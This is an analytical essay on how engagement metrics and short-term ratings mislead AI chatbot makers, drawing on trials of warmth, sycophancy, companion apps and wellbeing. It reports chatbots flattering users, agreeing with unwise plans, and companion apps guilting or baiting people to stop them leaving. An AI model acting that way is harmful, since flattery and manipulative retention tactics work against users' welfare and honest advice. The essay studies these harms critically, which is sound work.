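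The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

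Users liked HH in the test, and the ridicule days later came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so most people may well have gone on liking it. The rollback was also a response to a few days of reactions, and it fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI restored the version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The company kept that version because it didn't want to lose its gains in math, science and coding.

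Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause these signs. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 people would include about seven such users. If a new version doubled that number, the average rating would hardly change.

### Who was watching return visits?

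In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. By April 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his announcement set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

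Concern about heavy use had less influence. The company's safety researchers had considered encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break, after a study found that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that the idea made no progress for months.

Lambert disagrees with people who think OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose, and says that the leading people who train models' behavior don't think about retention at all. This is compatible with the reporting about usage targets, because one group can train the models while another chooses which one to release. Suppose ten candidate models differ by accident in how hard they are to stop using. If the company always releases the one with the most return visits, the product becomes harder to stop using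 even though nobody trained it for that.

*ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026. Eight states sued in October, alleging that the company deliberately worked to increase engagement and build dependency. The suits cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). No court had ruled on these allegations when the states filed.

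### When more use means less welfare

Usage data can mislead even a company that only wants to make its users happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show this with a model of a person scrolling through posts or videos. The person has an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a deliberate side, which thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate side's preferences as what the person really wants.

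Each item is worth v̄ on average to the deliberate side, while W is what the person would gain by doing something else. After each item, the deliberate side still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But with probability p an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the person moves on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". If the person opens the app at all, the expected number of items T and the expected welfare S are

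E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each equation, the first term covers the items the person wanted and the second covers the extra ones, which make the session longer and the person worse off. If E[S] is below zero, the person foresees this with their deliberate side and stays away.

The table works this through with W at 1 and v̄ at 1.5.

| Version | q | p | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
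|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.833 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| As moreish as users will accept | 0.8 | 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Slightly too moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

An A/B test on session length would score the second and third versions equally, though one gives users twice the welfare of the other. If the company kept increasing moreishness because sessions kept getting longer, it would reach 7.5 items, where people gain nothing from the app. After one more increase they would quit, so the company would see use climb steadily and then collapse.

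Moreish content isn't always bad. Suppose items that appeal more to the impulsive side are also better, so v̄ = 1.5 + 0.8p. Going from 5 items to 6 now raises welfare from 2.5 to 3.5. Welfare then falls, reaching zero at about 11 items. More use can therefore raise welfare at first and lower it later, and session length can't show where the change happens.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people foresee how long they will stay, which is optimistic because they often don't. Someone who expects to leave after five replies but stays for twelve may keep opening the app even though each visit leaves them worse off. The researchers also leave out how past use changes later enjoyment, so the losses from a growing habit would add to the harm described here.

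Use of a product can rise as its quality falls. Ron Kohavi and colleagues reported in 2012 that a bug had made search results on Microsoft's Bing much worse. Searches per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. The researchers recommended measuring how often people come back instead. That makes sense for a search engine, which people can easily abandon, but a lonely person may return to a companion app because they feel worse without it.

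### Replies to people saying goodbye

Companion apps offer a direct test of whether a product can keep people using it without pleasing them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot before leaving. Across three sets of conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and people said goodbye more often in longer conversations.

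The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted at something the user would miss, or acted as if the user needed permission to go. The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

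De Freitas and colleagues read the contrast with Flourish as a sign that design intent matters. One app is weak evidence for that, and the replies alone don't show whether a company planned them. A chatbot could learn to write clingy replies from romantic fiction in its training data, or from users who rewarded such replies.

To test such replies, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When Jessie said it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even a reply in which Jessie grabbed the user by the arm kept people for 63 seconds. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply and found that in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they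 wanted to leave, and that many people stayed only to be polite.

A further experiment with 1,160 people compared the "one more thing" hook with a neutral reply. After a 15-minute chat, people who got the hook were more curious (68 against 52 on a 100-point scale) but didn't expect to enjoy carrying on any more than the others did (57 against 58). A company that measured time spent would still have chosen the hook.

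Such tactics do not always make customers want to leave. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the arm-grabbing reply raised this likelihood from 46 to 74, and a reply that begged the user to stay raised it to 70. The "one more thing" reply, which had held people longest, made no significant difference, at 43.

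These results show that time spent can rise sharply while expected enjoyment stays the same. They all come from strangers whom researchers paid for a single conversation, and the extra time was under a minute and a half. They don't show that anyone fared worse afterwards.

### New users and missing users

A version can also do well in a test because it is new. Suppose a livelier voice raises use by 10% in the first week, 5% in the second and nothing from the fourth week on. A two-week test would show an average gain of 7.5%, and the company would release a voice that has no lasting effect on use.

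Growth can hide fading enjoyment in the same way. Suppose everyone rates an app 8 in their first month and 6 after that. The average rating will stay at 7 as long as half of each month's users are new. The company sees a steady score even though every user who stays enjoys the app less after the first month.

People who leave distort the ratings too. Suppose 1,000 people start using an app, and 600 rate it 8 while 400 rate it 4, for an average of 6.4. Three months later, 60 of those who rated it 8 and 300 of those who rated it 4 have left. The average among the remaining users is now 7.4, although nobody likes the app more. This bias could be large for companion apps, because De Freitas and colleagues note that many of them lose a lot of users in the long run. A company can correct the average by including the ratings of everyone who started, but it still won't know how the people who left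 are doing. Some may have quit lonelier than before, while others may have made friends and no longer need the app.

Heavy users also count for more in the data. If a company averages over conversations, someone who has thirty a week gets ten times the weight of someone who has three. A dependent user can easily be one of these heavy users.

The retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 shows why it is hard to judge a model's effects from the users who stay. Fortune (2026) reports that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the model daily, and that some of them protested, partly because its successor seemed cold. The model may have been good for them, or they may have come to feel bad without it, and their protest would sound much the same in either case. People who had stopped using GPT-4o months earlier had no reason to join in.

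### What feedback gets right

Feedback still has some value. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a user who asked for a working formula can tell at once if it doesn't work. Feedback is least reliable when the user can't check the result for months, as with advice about a marriage.

Return visits can reflect real usefulness too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users turn to ChatGPT more often over time and for more kinds of work. If novelty were most of the appeal, use should fall. The spread to new tasks is better evidence of usefulness than extra hours would be, because a person who returns only out of habit has little reason to try the chatbot on something new, such as a tax form. Some of the pattern may still arise because satisfied users stay and others leave.

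Subscriptions give companies a reason to look beyond the first week, because customers can reconsider each month whether the product is worth the price. Lambert points out that long chats also add computing costs without adding revenue under a flat fee, but notes that OpenAI still needs to protect its lead in users. A renewal doesn't prove a lasting benefit, however. In the earlier example, Tomas would gladly renew once he has the habit, even though he is worse off than if he had never started.

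Early reactions can also be too negative. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But some users called it cold and felt they had lost a friend, and in October 2025 Altman said ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Those users might have come to value a franker assistant, or they might have kept missing the old one. OpenAI could have found out by randomly assigning users to one version or the other for several months, but it would have had to tolerate complaints in the meantime.

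## Does the enjoyment of an AI companion fade, and does attachment fade with it?

Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025), in *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*, argue that people adapt to AI much as they adapt to other good changes. They expect satisfaction to rise logarithmically, more and more slowly, because users soon take new abilities for granted. They predict early excitement, then diminishing returns and a plateau, with occasional revivals. This conjecture about satisfaction leaves open whether attachment fades too, so a user who gets bored of a chatbot might still find it hard to give up.

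The most direct test comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited a census-matched sample of 2,026 UK adults to chat with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned how warm each person's model was.

### Doses of warmth

The researchers wanted to vary warmth in even steps, as a drug trial varies a dose. They didn't do this by prompting a model to be friendlier, because users can undo such instructions. When simulated users asked a prompted model to be less friendly, its warmth fell by about 4 points on a ten-point scale.

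Instead they changed the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers v, and added it to the activations h at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta:

h′ = h + λv

The researchers had trained v on pairs of warm and cool replies, so that adding it made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made cool ones more likely. The dose, λ, was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 in the trial. At λ = 1, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed an interest in the relationship. At λ = −1, it was formal and avoided all of these behaviours. In a check with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with the dose, while the replies stayed about equally coherent.

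The model's score on a standard sycophancy test also rose with λ, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. People who responded to the warm models may therefore have been responding partly to being agreed with.

The study also randomized whether people talked about personal and emotional topics or about UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier chats. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was from 0 to 100, and they reported their mood before and after. Once a week they answered questions about attachment. They completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connections and general wellbeing at the start and end of the month. A separate group of 1,506 people from the same pool had one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

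### The warm models lost most of their lead

After the first session, people rated the warm models (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cool ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cool models rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first, that is a fall of about 3 points and a rise of nearly 4. People tiring of warmth could explain the fall but not the rise. A study that followed only the warm models would have found a small decline and missed that people were coming to like the cool models more. The rise is also evidence against boredom with the study, which should have lowered both sets of ratings.

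Participants didn't find the warm models more helpful, either at the start or later. The average difference was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. People seem to have got used to the warm models' charm, while their view of the models' usefulness didn't change.

Personal conversations lost their appeal faster than conversations about policy. At first people found them 2.7 points more engaging, but this lead shrank by about 0.22 points per session, so it would have disappeared by about the thirteenth session. Averaged over the month, people also rated personal conversations 4 points less helpful.

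Ratings peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and the warmest model put some people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale and found that warmth had risen over those years. The median 2025 model scored about λ = 0.27, not far below the dose that people liked most.

### What the first session would have predicted

An evaluator with only the first-session ratings would credit the warm models with an 11-point advantage. If the lead fell in a straight line from 11 points to 4, its average over the month was

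(11 + 4) / 2 = 7.5

so the first session overstated the month's average by nearly half. The averages that Kirk and colleagues report are 7.4 points for likeability and 5.4 for engagingness. The engagingness figure is lower than the straight line implies, and if it is right, the first session overstated the average by a factor of two.

An error of this size can change which model a company releases. Suppose the company can either make its chatbot warmer or make another improvement that users value at a steady 9 points. A first-session test would favour warmth, 11 to 9. Averaged over the month, the other improvement is better, 9 to 7.5, and in the last session it leads by 5 points.

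But the direction of the difference was the same in the first session as after four weeks, when people still found the warm models more engaging. Whether the warm models would keep their lead depends on how it shrinks. If it went on shrinking by 0.36 points per session, the cool models would be about 3 points ahead after eight weeks. If it shrank by about 5% per session, the warm models would still be ahead by 1.4 points. Both patterns fit the drop from 11 points to 4 in the first month, so the trial gives little reason to prefer either forecast.

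### Attachment followed a different course

The researchers measured attachment mainly by separation distress, asking people each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. They also asked whether people felt that the model understood them, relied on it between sessions and were comfortable telling it personal things. The table shows how much higher scores were for the warm models than for the cool ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

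| Measure | Average lead of the warm models | Change in the lead over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 5.4 | Shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Likeable | 7.4 | Shrank |
| Helpful | 0.2 (no clear difference) | Steady |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 | Shrank |
| Sadness when conversations end | 6.0 | Grew |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

Sadness at parting rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with warmer models. Feeling understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and also fell faster with warmer models. Growing attachment is normal in a good friendship, but there understanding deepens as excitement fades. Kirk and colleagues found that people became sadder to leave the AI even as they felt less understood by it. The decline in feeling understood may not generalize, since *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful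 and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that people felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic chatbot over three weeks.

People can easily exaggerate sadness in self-reports, so the researchers also tested behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, but 44% chose to do it. These people had reported much more separation distress than the rest (66 versus 36). Among people who had talked to a model only once, 28% said goodbye.

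This test gives weaker support for the effect of warmth, because goodbye rates didn't differ significantly between the warm and cool models overall. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm model, but they were also fairly common with the coldest one. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people were curious how such a formal system would respond to a farewell. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse about it afterward, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other models.

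After a month with a warm model, participants were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future, and a month of personal conversations added 7.4 points. A single conversation had no clear effect on this, whether the model was warm or the conversation personal. After the month, participants with a warm model saw it more as a friend and less as a tool, by 14 points. This shift had appeared after a week and then held steady, while enjoyment declined.

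People who were lonelier and less connected at the start found the models less engaging than others did but expressed more demand for AI companionship. This is an association, and it held about equally for warm and cool models. Still, a company that used enjoyment ratings to judge demand among its loneliest users would underestimate it.

### Does this show dependence?

If wanting and liking can come apart, as Robinson and Berridge's theory holds, a trial like this should find people who want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for them by fitting two trend lines for each participant, one for liking (engaging and likeable) and one for wanting (separation distress). They sorted people by whether each line rose or fell:

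| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers call the 23.4% a dependency profile, but they did not diagnose anyone. They sorted people only by whether their liking and sadness rose or fell, so someone whose liking fell by a point over the month and whose sadness rose by a point counts the same as someone in real trouble.

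The table is also weaker evidence of a split between wanting and liking than it may seem. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 42.5%. If the two were unrelated, 29% of people would show both changes by chance. The actual share was lower, so liking and wanting mostly moved together.

Another problem is that separation distress rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the model. Someone who rated their sadness at 40 in each of the first three weeks and 46 in the fourth would count as a person whose wanting had grown all month, because the best straight line through those four points rises by 1.8 a week, close to the average in the trial. The late rise may mean that attachment had been growing all along but people noticed it only near the end, or that people are a little sad at the end of most things they have done every day for a month. The trial stopped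 when access did, so it didn't measure how long the sadness lasted.

The comparison between randomized groups is better evidence than the 23.4% itself, since these problems affect both groups. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 20 people who used a warm model instead of a cool one, one more showed the profile, or roughly 26% against 21%. The difference was one more in every 12 when they compared people who had personal conversations with a warm model to people who discussed policy with a cool one. So warmth probably made this pattern more common, though it was common with cool models too.

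Separation distress is also an imperfect measure of wanting. The researchers assigned the sessions and paid for them, so participants couldn't show how much they wanted the chatbot by choosing how often to return, whereas bored users outside a trial can simply leave. The study also gave people a reason to keep using the cool models during the several weeks it took to warm to them. Kirk and colleagues say it is unclear whether real users would stay that long.

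### No gain in wellbeing

Participants felt better after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cool one, by about 3 points out of 100, and this effect also shrank over the month. Kirk and colleagues found no detectable effect in the final questionnaires, which they combined into one score for emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and one for social health (loneliness and social connections). The warm models changed emotional health by −0.02 SD (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and social health by 0.05 SD (−0.04 to 0.13).

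These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small benefits or harms from warmth over a month. They don't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one, because everyone in the comparison had a chatbot.

People who spent the month discussing personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.09 SD. Topics were assigned at random, so the topic probably caused the difference, but either the personal conversations could have done harm or the policy ones could have done good. To find out which, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had talked to a model only once. The policy group was 0.16 SD better off than those people and the personal group was about the same, so the researchers concluded that the personal conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

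That conclusion is shaky, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. People who sign up for 21 sessions may differ from those who sign up for one, and a daily paid task may itself lift someone's mood. If either of these raised emotional health by 0.1 SD in the month-long trial, the political conversations raised it by only 0.06 SD and the personal ones lowered it by about 0.1 SD. The comparison of goodbyes, 44% against 28%, has the same weakness, because people who were keener on AI to begin with may have been more willing to commit to a month of it.

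### Repetition and personalization

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving a chatbot memory of its users had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it, although many companies expect memory to keep users interested for longer. Most people whose chatbot had memory did notice that it was personalized (84%, compared with 33% of the others). Memory also made people see the model as slightly more of a friend.

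*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested personalization more thoroughly. Each day for five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships. One group's chatbot was given no information about them, another's received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

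Repeated use increased closeness to the chatbot more than personalization did. In the group without personalization, closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth, and it rose at about the same rate in the other two groups. The average difference between any two groups was at most 0.06 points. People in all three groups also came to see the chatbot as more useful and competent, and said their conversations had become more intimate. People shared more personal details with the chatbot that had memory as the days passed, but they didn't describe their conversations as any more intimate than the other groups did.

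This can be consistent with the fading that Kirk and colleagues found. Akbulut and colleagues asked about closeness and usefulness, and people can feel closer to something that excites them less. Five days is also too short for much fading to show. At the rate in the longer trial, enjoyment of a warm model would fall by less than 1 point out of 100 between the first session and the fifth.

It is less certain that repetition itself caused the rise. The topic changed daily, from the foundations of a good relationship to planning a difficult conversation, and a chatbot may just be more useful for planning a conversation. Everyone in the study also used a chatbot every day, so there was no group without AI to compare them with. This also makes it unclear how much taking part in the study contributed to another finding, that after five days participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot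 for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts.

### After the first month

Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether people keep using a companion after the novelty wears off and they are no longer being paid. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active Character.AI users and followed up about a year later. Of the 439 who responded again, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether, while about three quarters still used them.

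That figure is probably too high for the original group, since people who have lost interest in chatbots have less reason to answer a survey about them. The share of original users still using chatbots would be 28% if everyone who didn't reply had quit, and 91% if none of them had. Continued use also doesn't establish continued attachment, because someone who once used a chatbot for companionship may now use one only for help with spreadsheets.

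Interviews with companion users in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) suggest that averages can hide large differences between users. One person created a character to help with a new job in healthcare, but over months of daily contact the conversation drifted away from work and the character came to matter to them. Another talked to their companion much less than before but still felt bonded to it, comparing it to "a little zoo that lives in my computer". Others had turned to a companion during a hard period and expected to need it less once that period ended. Usage data would show a decline both for the user who still felt bonded and for someone who had recovered from a hard period, but only the first would be upset if the company shut the product down.

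## Are people better off after weeks or months of chatbot use?

The trial by Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cool ones, so it couldn't show how people would have fared without a chatbot. Other researchers have compared chatbots with texting a stranger, playing word games, keeping a journal or doing nothing in particular. Their results range from small benefits to small harms, partly because some of these alternatives are better for people than others.

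### Relief after a conversation

Chatbots can make people feel less lonely for a while. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes experiments by Julian De Freitas in which lonely people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. The companion helped about as much as a conversation with another person, while an ordinary AI assistant helped only slightly, and YouTube, video games and social media did little. In another experiment, people talked to a companion every day for a week, and it kept reducing their loneliness throughout. People also underestimated how much a chat would help.

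A person can feel less lonely after every chatbot conversation and still be no less lonely overall. Suppose a woman's loneliness is 50 each evening on a scale from 20 to 80, a chat lowers it to 44, and by the next evening it is back at 50. Researchers who question her just before and after each chat will find a 6-point drop every day, but if they compare her score before the first chat with her score before the chat three weeks later, they will find no change.

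UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes Elizabeth Dunn's trial, in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a first-year they didn't know, writing one sentence a day in a journal, or chatting with Sam, a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend. Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. But on day 15, only those who had texted another student were less lonely than at the start, and the chatbot had done no more to reduce loneliness than the journal.

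Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, the study's lead author, suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it separately. Unlike Sam, a fellow first-year could also become a friend on campus.

After the two weeks, students who had texted a peer were the most likely to continue, followed by the group that used the chatbot Sam and then the journal group. Ranking the activities by return visits would therefore have put the best one first. It would also have put Sam above the journal, although the two did equally little for loneliness.

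### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle as a non-social comparison. They checked participation with screenshots, and both groups did their activity on about 6.6 days a week.

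Among the 155 people who finished the Replika trial, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a questionnaire score covering things like belonging and enjoyment of time with others. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.3 SD either way, so Replika could have helped or harmed people by a modest amount without the trial detecting it.

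The Replika users did report a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks (about 1.95 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), but the difference had disappeared by day 21. This wish isn't clearly good or bad, because it could lead someone to phone a friend or to open the app again.

Users' own opinions of Replika would have made its effects look better. People who saw it as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had improved their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends, but seeing it as humanlike had no significant relationship with their scores for social health. They may have noticed a real improvement that the questionnaire was too general to detect, or they may have credited a chatbot they liked with an improvement it hadn't caused.

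### Talking about personal problems

Researchers have also tested whether discussing personal problems with a chatbot helps. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group talked about hobbies and interests. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood and health into one wellbeing score, and measured it before the conversation, just after it and two to three weeks later.

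Relative to their starting levels, people who had discussed a personal issue scored 0.09 points lower on wellbeing right after the conversation than people who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Chatting about hobbies had briefly raised people's wellbeing, which then returned to roughly its starting level.

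Three quarters of those who discussed a personal issue said at the follow-up that they had acted on the chatbot's advice, compared with about 60% of the hobby group. Those who followed the advice on a personal issue improved by 0.11 points more than those who didn't. This is weak evidence that the advice worked, because the difference was larger in the hobby group, at 0.17 points. Luettgau and colleagues did not assign anyone to follow advice, and people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to take suggestions and to feel better a few weeks later.

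A single conversation is a weak treatment, though, and a longer trial might have found more. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged over 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. At first, voice seemed to relieve loneliness better than text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones.

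Kirk and colleagues also found slightly worse emotional health after a month of personal conversations than after a month of talking about policy. So in three trials, people assigned to discuss personal matters ended up no better off than people who discussed something else. But they were following researchers' instructions, often on a day when nothing much was wrong. Someone who turns to a chatbot after a breakup might benefit more, or might be easier to harm.

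The best-known result of the MIT and OpenAI trial is that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and socialized less, according to Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT*. Although the trial was randomized, this result is only an association, because participants chose how long to talk. Lonely people may have talked for longer.

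### A wellbeing app that helped students

The clearest benefits appeared in a trial of Flourish, an app built to improve students' wellbeing. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, talks with them briefly and suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal, going for a walk or complimenting someone. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US colleges to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to go on a waiting list.

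Students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by 0.23 SD at week 4 and 0.33 SD at week 6. They also did better over time on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing (a broad measure of meaning, engagement and relationships). The app made no detectable difference to negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or students' confidence in their academic ability.

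Some of these benefits could be detected only with a comparison group. App users' scores for mindfulness and flourishing stayed about level over the six weeks, while the scores of people on the waiting list fell as the term went on. In the earlier notation, W₁ hardly changed but W₀ declined, as it did for people who stayed single in the marriage studies.

The trial's results are promising but not settled. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so students knew whether they had been given the app, and those who had it may have expected to feel better and answered accordingly. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also tested about a dozen outcomes, of which six improved. For each of the six, the chance of a trend at least that large if the app did nothing was between 2% and 4%, and none would survive a strict correction for the number of tests. Six such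 results would rarely occur by chance in twelve independent tests, but these outcomes overlap, so a single chance fluctuation could have moved several together.

Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and De Freitas advises the company and owns shares in it. The colleagues who recruited students and collected the data had no such ties. De Freitas's stake is also relevant to his study of farewells, in which Flourish was the only app that never tried to manipulate users into staying.

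### When the chatbot always agrees

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to testing what happens when a company gives people the replies they like. The researchers first asked 228 people what they wanted when they needed advice. People cared far more about being understood and recognized by someone close to them than by an AI, but valued practical information about equally from either. In a second experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic chatbot, which supported whatever they thought, or a neutral one, which laid out several perspectives without taking sides. People felt more understood (by 0.54 SD) and more recognized (by 0.73 SD) by the sycophantic chatbot, but found it no more informative.

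In a third experiment with 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected, after one conversation, that making someone close to them understand the same situation would take slightly more effort (0.18 SD). They were also slightly more inclined to feel they had already talked about it enough (0.26 SD).

To see whether this would build up, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreeing with the user could do harm.

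People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did and did not report feeling significantly less understood by them. But they felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge human company. If so, this is a form of hedonic treadmill in which users get used to the chatbot and then find their friends slightly less satisfying.

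Talking to a sycophantic chatbot instead of a neutral one made people 0.20 SD less happy with their social lives. This doesn't show that using no chatbot would have made them happier with their social lives. The three styles of chatbot had similar effects on people's general mood, so a study that measured only mood would have missed this difference.

In a final experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each kind of chatbot, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

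A company that ran this comparison on its users would have good evidence for releasing the sycophantic version. If the results of the longer trial carried over, after three weeks those users would be somewhat less satisfied with the people around them and would have no obvious reason to blame the chatbot. Letting users pick a style would not solve the problem, since most people in the experiment had just tried the alternatives and still preferred a chatbot that agreed with them.

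### Why the trials disagree

The table sets the trials side by side.

| Trial | People | Length | Chatbot compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC Psychology | 296 students | 2 weeks | Texting a peer; a journal | Less lonely only after texting a peer |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 weeks | Word games | No clear difference in loneliness or social health |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 adults | One chat, then 2–3 weeks | A chat about hobbies | No lasting difference in wellbeing |
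| MIT and OpenAI | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Other voices and topics | Slightly lonelier after personal topics |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 adults | 3 weeks | Neutral AI | Less satisfied with social life |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 students | 6 weeks | A waiting list | Better on six outcomes, none of them clinical |

Much of the disagreement could come from what chatbot use is compared with. Suppose a student would end a term with a loneliness score of 50 if she did nothing new, as on a waiting list, 48 if she kept a journal, 48 if she talked to a chatbot and 45 if she texted a classmate. The chatbot makes her 2 points less lonely than the waiting list would, no less lonely than the journal would, and 3 points lonelier than texting a classmate would. All three results are correct. To judge whether a product is good for its users, an evaluator has to ask what they would otherwise do.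 Few would otherwise be on a waiting list or text a stranger every day.

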